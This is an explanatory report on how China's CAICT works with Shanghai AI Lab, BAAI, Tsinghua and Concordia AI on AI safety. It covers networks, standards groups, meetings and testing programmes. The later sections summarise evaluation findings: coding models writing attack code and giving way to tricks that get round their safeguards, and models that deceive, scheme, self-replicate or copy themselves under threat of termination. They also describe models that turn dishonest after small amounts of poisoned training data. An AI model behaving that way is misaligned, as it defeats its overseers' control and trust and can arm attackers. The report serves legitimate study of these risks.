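# How CAICT works with Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI, Tsinghua and Concordia AI on AI safety

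## The five organisations and whom they answer to

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It tests AI models, writes policy papers, helps draft standards and brings companies together to discuss safety. Four other Chinese organisations do related work and often appear alongside it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are research institutes that receive government money. Tsinghua is a university whose professors advise the government, and Concordia AI is a social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Appearing together is weak evidence that these organisations work together, so it helps to know first what each one is, who funds it and who can tell it what to do.

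### What "safety" means here

Mandarin uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so the same word appears in "AI safety", "national security" and "cybersecurity". A Chinese document about AI *anquan* may therefore cover models that help someone build a weapon, leaked data, politically forbidden content, or all of these. Elmgren and Guest (2024) report in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that BAAI's testing platform, FlagEval, had a "safety and values" category that included both help with cyberattacks and slander of the Communist Party. They also cite the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who argues that when the Party has called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it has mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

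CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, before the present AI safety community had formed, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). (DigiChina is a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.) CAICT therefore did not pick up *anquan* from the international AI summits that began in 2023. But the word covers much besides runaway AI, so the date doesn't show that CAICT was worrying about that in 2018. An earlier DigiChina profile, *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018), lists "AI safety and ethics" among the subjects of the academy's recent white papers. If that is the same publication, as seems likely, DigiChina has translated *anquan* as both "security" and "safety".

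*Frontier risk* means severe harm from the most capable AI models. A joint framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sets "red lines", meaning outcomes to be ruled out altogether, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of human control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same red lines to models whose weights anyone can download.

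An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body whose job is to study, test or reduce risks from AI. Britain and the United States set up the first two in late 2023. Both do technical research (mainly tests for dangerous capabilities), help set standards, and cooperate with others at home and abroad. Some later institutes deal mainly with present harms such as privacy violations and bias, and others with catastrophic risks, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, a change that would be lost in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

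### CAICT, its ministry and its industry alliance

CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a guide to its products and services, describes the academy as a research "public institution" directly under MIIT. Public institutions are the Chinese category for state bodies that provide services such as research, teaching or medicine. According to the guide, CAICT took a leading part in drafting 17 national-level government papers and 112 for ministries from 2013 onwards. These figures are CAICT's own, from a brochure meant to win clients, but they suggest that it writes a good part of what its ministry, and sometimes the central government, issues.

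CAICT, formerly the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, grew out of telecommunications, and in 2018 it was a key technical certifier in China's 5G trials. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sat on working groups of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. DigiChina read CAICT's white papers from that period partly as an attempt by MIIT to secure a role in new technologies while several centres of power in the party-state were competing to set the rules. CAICT has tested AI systems as an outside examiner since 2018, and its AI Safety Benchmark dates from 2024. Its 2023 paper on the governance of large models covered risks ranging from sexist stereotypes to AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI.

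MIIT is only one of the ministries and agencies that shape Chinese AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator and censor, must review generative AI before companies can offer it to the public. Elmgren and Guest expect that the Cyberspace Administration would probably make the decision if the state ever blocked a model on safety grounds. CAICT's tests cannot block a model, and several experts told the two researchers that companies take them largely because a good score helps to sell a product.

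CAICT has no veto, but it has the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Singer and colleagues call the alliance an industry consortium guided by MIIT, while Elmgren and Guest say that CAICT leads it. The two descriptions are compatible, since the ministry has long taken part in overseeing industry alliances through CAICT. By a 2021 count, AIIA had more than 500 members, mostly large companies that do not specialise in AI. It runs its working groups on safety governance, ethics and law jointly with CAICT. CAICT also houses an MIIT "key laboratory" for AI evaluation, whose website is a subdomain of AIIA's.

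The ministry, CAICT and AIIA overlap heavily, so a statement in AIIA's name is poor evidence of what Chinese industry would say independently. But the arrangement does help CAICT reach companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, credits AIIA with bringing companies into CAICT's tests. Seventeen companies also signed the AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, through AIIA in December 2024.

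Three people from CAICT come up repeatedly. Yu Xiaohui began in the 1990s as a researcher on network routing and traffic control. By 2019 he was a vice-president of the academy and secretary-general of another industry alliance, for the industrial internet, according to 中国江苏网's profile *余晓晖 中国信息通信研究院副院长、工业互联网产业联盟秘书长* (2019). Wei Kai is a vice-chair of WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. Hu Naying works on AI safety and governance.

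### Two laboratories with different paymasters

Shanghai AI Lab opened in 2020 and was announced at that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The Shanghai municipal government funds it, and it may also receive national funding, though the evidence for that is unofficial. Its purpose is to support China's AI industry and produce original research. Safety is not its stated focus, but it has produced one of the larger bodies of safety work in the country, including tests of whether models will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

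Shanghai AI Lab's first director, Tang Xiao'ou, founded the computer-vision company SenseTime and died in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had spent many years as a researcher at IBM, succeeded him by mid-2024. Zhou argues that safety techniques have fallen behind what models can do, and he proposes an "AI-45° Law" under which the two should advance at the same pace. He also chairs WG9, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of his deputies there. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive.

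BAAI, sometimes called the Zhiyuan Institute after its Chinese name, gets its funding from the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It develops large AI models and hosts what may be China's most prestigious AI conference. Elmgren and Guest judge that its main contribution to safety has been to bring people together. Its 2023 and 2024 conferences had safety forums with foreign speakers, and it helped to host one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

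Wang Zhongyuan is BAAI's president. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, two other senior figures there, have spoken publicly about extreme risks. In 2021 Huang co-wrote one of the most detailed academic papers in Mandarin on how very capable AI might escape human control, but he did not list BAAI as his affiliation. A professor's or director's opinion is easy to document, but with these organisations it is often unclear whether the institution shares it.

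Neither laboratory reports to MIIT as CAICT does. Shanghai AI Lab depends on the Shanghai city government, and BAAI depends on the Beijing city government and a ministry other than MIIT. When either laboratory works with CAICT, it is working with a body that answers to a different part of the government, so the fact that all three are state bodies does not explain the cooperation.

### Tsinghua's separate units

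Tsinghua is a public university in Beijing, and "Tsinghua" in a list of participants can mean several things. Three of its units matter for AI safety.

The Institute for AI International Governance, founded in 2020, does policy research and runs a yearly international forum. Xue Lan, who leads it, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control.

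The Center for International Security and Strategy is mainly a foreign-policy centre, with AI governance as one of its four research areas. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads it and is also honorary president of Xue's institute, which is on the same campus. The centre's best-known work on AI is an unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The dialogue had reached its tenth round by mid-2024 and covered AI in weapons systems, AI in the control of nuclear weapons, and a shared glossary of terms.

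Andrew Yao is based at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, a computer science institute whose undergraduate "Yao Class" has supplied founders and researchers to many Chinese AI companies and laboratories. He also heads the university's newer College of AI and is the only Turing Award winner in China. He is blunter about the danger from AI than almost anyone of his standing. At WAIC in 2024 he said that humanity had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than itself, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

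Tsinghua's professors have more room to speak than ministry staff do, but the university still has close ties to the Party. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and academics are among the main people who bring policy ideas to the leadership. That helps to explain why a scientist like Yao or a former diplomat like Fu can say alarming things in public and still be useful to the government.

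### How independent is Concordia AI?

Concordia AI describes itself as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI while keeping the benefits. It mentions no parent ministry or funders in that description. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore. It publishes an annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, and in July 2026 it launched a new version of its platform for tracking risks in frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

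Concordia AI is independent in the sense that no ministry owns it, but it does not contrast sharply with the other four organisations. Its founder and head, Brian Tse, is an expert member of AIIA's safety committee, an adviser to WAIC and an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. The first post puts him inside the alliance that CAICT leads. Private bodies in China also usually work under more official influence than their Western counterparts. The other four organisations are a ministry's drafting office, two laboratories with city funding and a university full of well-connected professors, and they do not take orders from a single authority. There is not much evidence on how freely Concordia AI could quarrel with CAICT in public.

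Concordia AI is also one of the main English-language sources on the other four organisations. Outside researchers rely on its newsletter and reports, so much of what foreigners know about these relationships comes from an organisation that takes part in them.

### The picture in October 2024

Elmgren and Guest made the most systematic early attempt to sort these bodies by function, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. China had no official AI safety institute at the time, and foreign institutes wanted to know which Chinese organisations to talk to. Elmgren and Guest read English-language reporting, ran searches in Mandarin, and checked Chinese government websites for organisations doing the work of the British and American institutes. To qualify, an organisation had to perform at least one of the core functions and either belong to the government or have close links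 with it. They identified five as the most promising.

| Organisation | Core functions it performed | Recommended for engagement on |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Research and evaluations, standards, international cooperation | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Research and evaluations, standards, international cooperation | Research and evaluations, international cooperation |
| BAAI | Research and evaluations, standards, international cooperation | International cooperation |
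| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | International cooperation |
| TC260 | Standards | Standards |

The last column is advice to foreigners, not a division of labour that the Chinese organisations had agreed among themselves. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI each did some of everything, and all three ran their own testing platforms. Some of the advice was also based on little evidence. The study recommended Shanghai AI Lab for international cooperation mostly because the lab intended to do more of it, and Elmgren and Guest knew of no international safety cooperation that the lab had organised itself. Concordia AI, which lacked the required government link, appears in the study as a source and as a partner of CAICT.

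IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* also records that Beijing and Shanghai had each just set up a body with "AI safety" in its name, perhaps in the hope that it would become the official Chinese institute, but neither did. In February 2025 China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight existing institutions, as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Tsinghua are members, but Concordia AI is not. Since August 2025, the study's web page has carried a note that the study already covered most of the network's members.

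## Shared memberships, meetings and joint papers

CAICT belongs to CnAISDA, the standards group WG9 and AIIA's safety committee, each of which also includes at least one of the other four organisations. It is also credited alongside three of them on a 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, an international body that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, China.

| | CAICT | Shanghai AI Lab | BAAI | Tsinghua | Concordia AI |
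|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Founder | Founder | Founder | Founder; supplies the address | Not a founder |
| WG9 leadership | Wei Kai, vice-chair | Zhou Bowen, chair | None | None | None |
| World Internet Conference report, 2025 | Guo Sumin, Hu Naying | Qiao Yu | Bu Yuyan | Tang Xinhua | Not listed |
| AIIA safety committee | Leads the alliance | Not known | Not known | Not known | Brian Tse, expert member |

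"Not known" means just that. AIIA's committee may well include people from the two laboratories or from Tsinghua.

### A network with a Tsinghua address

CnAISDA's eight founders are CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Two of them, CAICT and CCID, sit under MIIT. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising founder because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may represent AI development among members more concerned with safety.

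The network formed after months of debate over who should lead a Chinese AI safety institute and what form it should take. Several groups seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", close to the name that CnAISDA now uses in Chinese. The government avoided choosing one group by bringing existing institutions together. Joint membership is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, since institutions competing for the same role could all become founders without agreeing to work together.

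In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English. Its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Members that tested models did so separately, and CnAISDA had no visible part in the testing.

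The government's role has become a little clearer since then. Singer and colleagues were unsure which department had backed the network, but thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs one of the commission's centres, said in a speech that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". This was the first public confirmation of that support by an official, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Huo's position is consistent with the commission having backed the network, but doesn't prove that it did.

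CnAISDA's organisation shows less sign of change. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance still called it a "collaborative network" in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (July 2026), and mentioned no staff or budget. Three of the dialogue's four co-hosts were Tsinghua units. CnAISDA probably still relies on its members' staff, most of all Tsinghua's.

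CnAISDA's standing abroad may also be less secure than it was. While it was still new, Geopolitechs predicted in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that a world AI organisation proposed by China would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Governments signed that organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. But CnAISDA held an international meeting there within days, and Tsinghua's institute wrote afterwards that CnAISDA would continue to represent China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

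### What the standards group can decide

WG9 is smaller than CnAISDA, and its work is more clearly defined. TC260 announced it on 20 March 2026. AI Safety in China explains that until then a special working group on emerging technologies had handled most of TC260's work on AI safety, along with other subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. BAAI, Tsinghua and Concordia AI hold none of these five posts, though they could still take part as ordinary members.

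The chair of a standards working group usually sets the agenda, runs the meetings and judges when members agree enough for a draft to move on. Vice-chairs stand in for the chair and often oversee particular drafts. Neither the chair nor the vice-chairs can issue a standard. A draft national standard normally goes out for public comment, then to the parent committee, and then to the national standards authority for approval. Zhou and Wei can therefore have a lot of influence over what the group writes and how soon, but others can still change or stop a draft.

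On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

- grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- the safety of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision
- guardrails for AI models
- data security and personal information

WG9 must also propose an overall system of AI safety standards. TC260 published a first blueprint in January 2025, and AI Safety in China expected revising it to be one of the group's early tasks. For these tasks, people from CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab will have to agree on wording with each other and the security agencies. WG9 is therefore better evidence of a working relationship than CnAISDA, whose members can appear at the same events without doing any work together.

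Shanghai AI Lab has its own research on maturity, one of the six subjects. In July 2026 Xu Jia, a researcher there, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" at CnAISDA's meeting in Shanghai. The lab may be doing early work for TC260's standard on maturity, although Tsinghua's institute did not connect the two when it reported the talk.

TC260's best-known document on AI safety, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, is less informative about who works with whom. In the preface, TC260 says it brought together specialised bodies, research institutes and companies to draft the text under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. That description would fit CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, but also dozens of other organisations. The existence of WG9 doesn't settle who took part either, because TC260 had already produced two versions of the framework, in 2024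 and 2025, before it set the group up.

### A shared credit and a committee seat

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2025), a World Internet Conference report, is the only publication on which CAICT, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua all have named contributors. It proposes an international system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

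The credit is weaker evidence of collaboration than a joint paper would be. The list of experts and contributors spans more than 40 organisations and covers members of the conference's AI safety programme, invited experts, and people who supplied text or comments. Hu Naying of CAICT and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab could each have sent comments without speaking to each other. A separate writing group did the drafting, with members from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, and a few other bodies, including the conference itself. None came from CAICT or the other four organisations.

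The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that in March 2026 Zeng presented the outline of another report to a meeting with more than 50 experts. The report is on the risks of frontier AI and how countries might coordinate their responses. At the conference's Wuzhen summit that November, Hu of CAICT argued that international governance needs standards bodies to write technical rules and forums like Wuzhen to build agreement. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展*, by 龚, 王 and colleagues (2026) in the *Science and Technology Daily*, gave her title as deputy director for safety governance at CAICT's AI research institute.

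Concordia AI is not among CnAISDA's founders or WG9's leaders, and it does not appear in the conference report. Its formal link with CAICT is Brian Tse's seat on AIIA's safety committee, which remains active. *The AI Security Governance Seminar in the Era of Intelligent Agents* (GMT8 Press, 2026) announced that the committee would hold a seminar on AI agents on 17 June 2026. Such committees range from regular working bodies to lists of names, and Tse's seat alone doesn't show which kind this one is.

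### Meetings from 2024 to 2026

Concordia AI held a forum on frontier AI safety on 5 July 2024, during WAIC. Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, spoke. According to Concordia AI, the forum covered research, testing, safety guidance and international cooperation. It is an early sign of contact between Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI, a year before they published their joint risk framework.

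CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired it. Andrew Yao spoke about the need for international cooperation. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, described China's work on AI safety standards and what its industry was doing, including the AI Safety Commitments and CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. The Tsinghua institute recorded in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that people from BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab also took part.

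At the Paris meeting, CnAISDA distributed a six-point initiative that called for scientific agreement on "risks and red lines", and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. CnAISDA also asked governments and institutes to share information on safety standards. The initiative did not commit CAICT or the other members to anything specific, but it included catastrophic risk in a document issued in the name of their shared network.

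The International Dialogues on AI Safety held their fourth meeting from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai. Leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada run the series, and Yao is one of its main conveners. The participants issued the "Shanghai Consensus", which warns that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. It calls for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and more research into systems that are safe by design. Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Brian Tse and research scientists from Shanghai AI Lab signed it. Concordia AI's partial list of signatories includes no one from CAICT.

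The next large meeting was a three-hour plenary on development and safety, which CnAISDA organised on 26 July, the first day of WAIC. It was the first WAIC main forum or plenary devoted to safety. The speakers included Yao and Xue Lan from Tsinghua, CAICT head Yu Xiaohui, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because of CAICT's influence on testing and policy. Huo Fupeng praised Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

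CnAISDA also released a new version of the AI Safety Commitments at the plenary. The original had come out through AIIA, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as part of CAICT. This time the network's members launched the pledges together, and CnAISDA described the initiative as "led and promoted by" CAICT. Of all the meetings, this one is the best evidence that CnAISDA helps CAICT, because it gave a CAICT project the backing of Tsinghua, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab and a place on the main programme of WAIC. It is unclear how much those three contributed to the text, but CnAISDA's wording suggests that CAICT did most of the work.

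On the evening of 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people. Attendees included delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore and several other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. The co-hosts were Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, its Center for International Security and Strategy, Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. Yao gave the opening remarks and presented his team's recent work on automated safety testing. Xue Lan spoke on assessing national AI capability, Xu Wei of Yao's institute on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab on the maturity model.

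The participants discussed how to test models, how countries might recognise each other's standards, and what AI safety institutes are for. At WG9's first meeting in March, Zhou Bowen had suggested exploring ways for countries to accept each other's test results. CAICT has an obvious interest in this, since it specialises in testing and standards and runs one of China's main testing programmes. Yet the speakers Tsinghua's institute named at the CnAISDA event all came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, and the institute mentioned CAICT only as a founder of CnAISDA. Someone from CAICT may have been among the 70 guests.

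Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at the same WAIC. The headline speakers were Bengio, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations. The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, 人民網日本語版, described what is almost certainly the same forum in *AIセキュリティガバナンスの成果が上海で発表* (2026), since the title matches and it took place on 19 July, the day Concordia AI launched its new monitoring platform at WAIC. The news site reported that more than 20 experts and policymakers attended and that the organisers presented five pieces of work, ranging from technical tools to emergency plans. It mentioned experts from Chinese research institutions without naming any, so CAICT may have attended, but this is unconfirmed.

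### Research partners

CAICT carries out technical research with universities. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf, spread quickly through China and alarmed the authorities. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a flaw in the program and published a patch for it, as AI Safety in China reported. Neither university is a founder of CnAISDA.

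Tsinghua worked on OpenClaw at about the same time with a different partner, the financial technology company Ant Group. Together they published a security framework that covers five layers of the program's life cycle. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance released a tool for auditing OpenClaw. CAICT and Tsinghua, which both helped found the same safety network, published separately on an urgent problem that interested them both, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

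The other organisations have closer ties among themselves. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote their risk framework together, and Concordia AI's technical staff also contributed to the follow-up report that tested 18 models against it. Concordia AI and two Tsinghua units, the Institute for AI International Governance and the Center for International Security and Strategy, have co-hosted two workshops on how countries should handle an AI crisis, first during WAIC 2025 and then alongside the Munich Security Conference in early 2026. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Oxford groups also co-hosted both workshops, but CAICT did not co-host either.

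Of the four, Concordia AI comes closest to having a bilateral tie with CAICT. Elmgren and Guest described Concordia AI as CAICT's partner in 2024, and Tse's seat on AIIA's committee somewhat supports that description. CAICT's clearest links with Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Tsinghua are through larger groups.

CAICT may still have joint projects with those three, since much of this work leaves little public trace. The 2025 crisis workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there. CAICT drafts many papers for ministries, and an outside scientist who helps with one may never be credited. CAICT has also tended to publish its test results without naming the models. BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab both build models, so either could have submitted one for testing without outsiders knowing. Newsletters and event reports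 are also a poor guide to ordinary academic collaboration. A search of Chinese and English journals for papers with authors from both CAICT and one of the four would be a much better test.

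## What each organisation tests and publishes

CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI all test how far AI models can help with cyberattacks. In February 2026 CAICT added loss of human control to its benchmark, a risk the other two were already testing for. This overlap suggests that the five organisations have not divided the work among themselves. The three differ more in which models they test, what they measure and how much they tell the public than in which risks they test for.

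### How CAICT's benchmark runs

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. In each round, it invites Chinese companies to register their models, tests the models, issues certificates and announces the results. It scheduled testing for the first round of 2026 for June and July, according to ChinAI. Companies could enter coding models, smartphones with built-in AI, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. Much of this is ordinary product testing, which fits companies' commercial reasons for taking part.

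CAICT's habit of leaving out model names probably makes companies more willing to register, since a bad score won't embarrass them publicly. It also prevents outsiders from checking a result or seeing whether a particular model has improved. Companies that expect to do badly can stay away, so the models CAICT tests in these rounds may be safer than the average model on the market.

The 2024 version of CAICT's benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. It also tested for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The first update of 2025 dealt only with hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% in all 15 models it tested, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, first concluded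 that the benchmark had narrowed to hallucinations, but later corrected himself because he had missed a set of tests on coding models. He rated CAICT's benchmark the best of three Chinese benchmarks for regular updates.

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. It added "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport, and tests for AI agents and the platforms they run on. AI Safety in China called this the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

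The first results under the new version were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The new tests were a useful addition because older chatbot tests would miss harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong files, by an agent whose text is harmless. The categories that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it gave no clear date for testing the rest. It is unclear whether CAICT has since run any of its frontier tests for deception or loss of control.

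### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's test of coding models is one of its better-documented evaluations. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open-source models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. Fuller results followed in its November report on AI safety. CAICT looked both for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It used three kinds of task, which AI Safety in China summarised:

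- **Writing code from a description.** People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- **Rewriting existing code.** The models resisted 53.7% of malicious requests.
- **Explaining code.** The models made mistakes, but CAICT thought this task offered less scope for misuse.

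CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium and two high. Its overall verdict was medium.

The percentages are more informative than the ratings, which combine accidents with misuse, so a medium rating could reflect buggy code, weak safeguards or both. The percentages show that in mid-2025 a person with little skill could often get these models to write something harmful that worked. They don't measure how much the models helped, which depends on what the same person could have done with a search engine or a ready-made hacking tool. Because the models are open, users can retrain them to refuse less, so a good refusal rate in CAICT's laboratory may not last long outside it.

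In the published ratings, 11 of the 15 models were medium or high risk. DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. That minimum doesn't show whether Alibaba did better or worse than its rivals, which a customer would want to know.

### Yellow lines, red lines and the laboratory's own tests

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in the same month as CAICT's coding ratings. The framework is a procedure for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to release or develop further. It uses two kinds of threshold. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on the principle that Zhou Bowen promotes, gave an early account of them.

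Red lines are outcomes to rule out, such as a model making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. A yellow line is an early warning that marks a specific situation that could lead to such an outcome. To set a yellow line, a developer considers where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For instance, a model that can spot errors in a laboratory procedure is more worrying on a public website than inside one hospital's research department.

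A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and restrict who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both until it has reduced the risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers should start this work before training, by predicting what a model will be able to do, and continue it after release. Like CAICT's ratings, the framework isn't binding.

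The laboratory then tried the method on 18 models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten were foreign, from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers first measured general abilities such as coding, reasoning and mathematics, to compare ability with risk, and then tested seven areas of risk. They ran some of the tests with Inspect, the British AI safety institute's free testing software. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) names every model, none of which crossed a red line. A second version followed in February 2026.

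| Area of risk | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | More complex attacks, for a total of 32 test environments |
| AI research without human control | All green | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying itself while under threat of termination |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
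| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer models, and training to resist manipulation |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most | No update |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and said that a firmer answer would need a detailed study of how an attack might happen. But the February version has no new tests in this area. Newer models tended to get worse safety scores than older ones on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, even where they stayed in the green zone.

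The second version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of 13 newer models, eight of them from Chinese companies. In the tests, a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training examples were bad. A new training method made models harder to manipulate, reducing the shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working. All the listed authors are from Shanghai AI Lab. The lab's safety group describes the new version as an incremental update on its website, AI45Lab.

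The laboratory's results on cyberattacks seem to contradict CAICT's because the two measured different things. CAICT mostly tested whether a model would write harmful code for someone who asked, while the laboratory tested whether a model could find a weakness and carry out a complete attack. In July 2025 the laboratory put every model in the green zone, whereas CAICT rated most of the coding models it tested as medium or high risk. Both had tested models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

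PACEbench, a set of cyberattack tests that the laboratory built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how large that difference was. AI Safety in China reported that seven models could exploit some individual weaknesses but did much worse against networks of several machines. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls. So in 2025 a model could be quite willing to help an attacker but still be bad at carrying out attacks itself. The two sets of tests complement each other, though I would need evidence of joint planning to call that a division of labour.

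### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

The laboratory's results describe models at one moment and go out of date quickly. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its tests at intervals so that readers can follow trends. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia AI built the platform because developers assess their own models in different ways and without independent checks, and because outside tests are often one-offs.

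The first version, from late 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI tested them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, and turned the results into a risk index for each area. All four indices had risen sharply over the previous year. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not.

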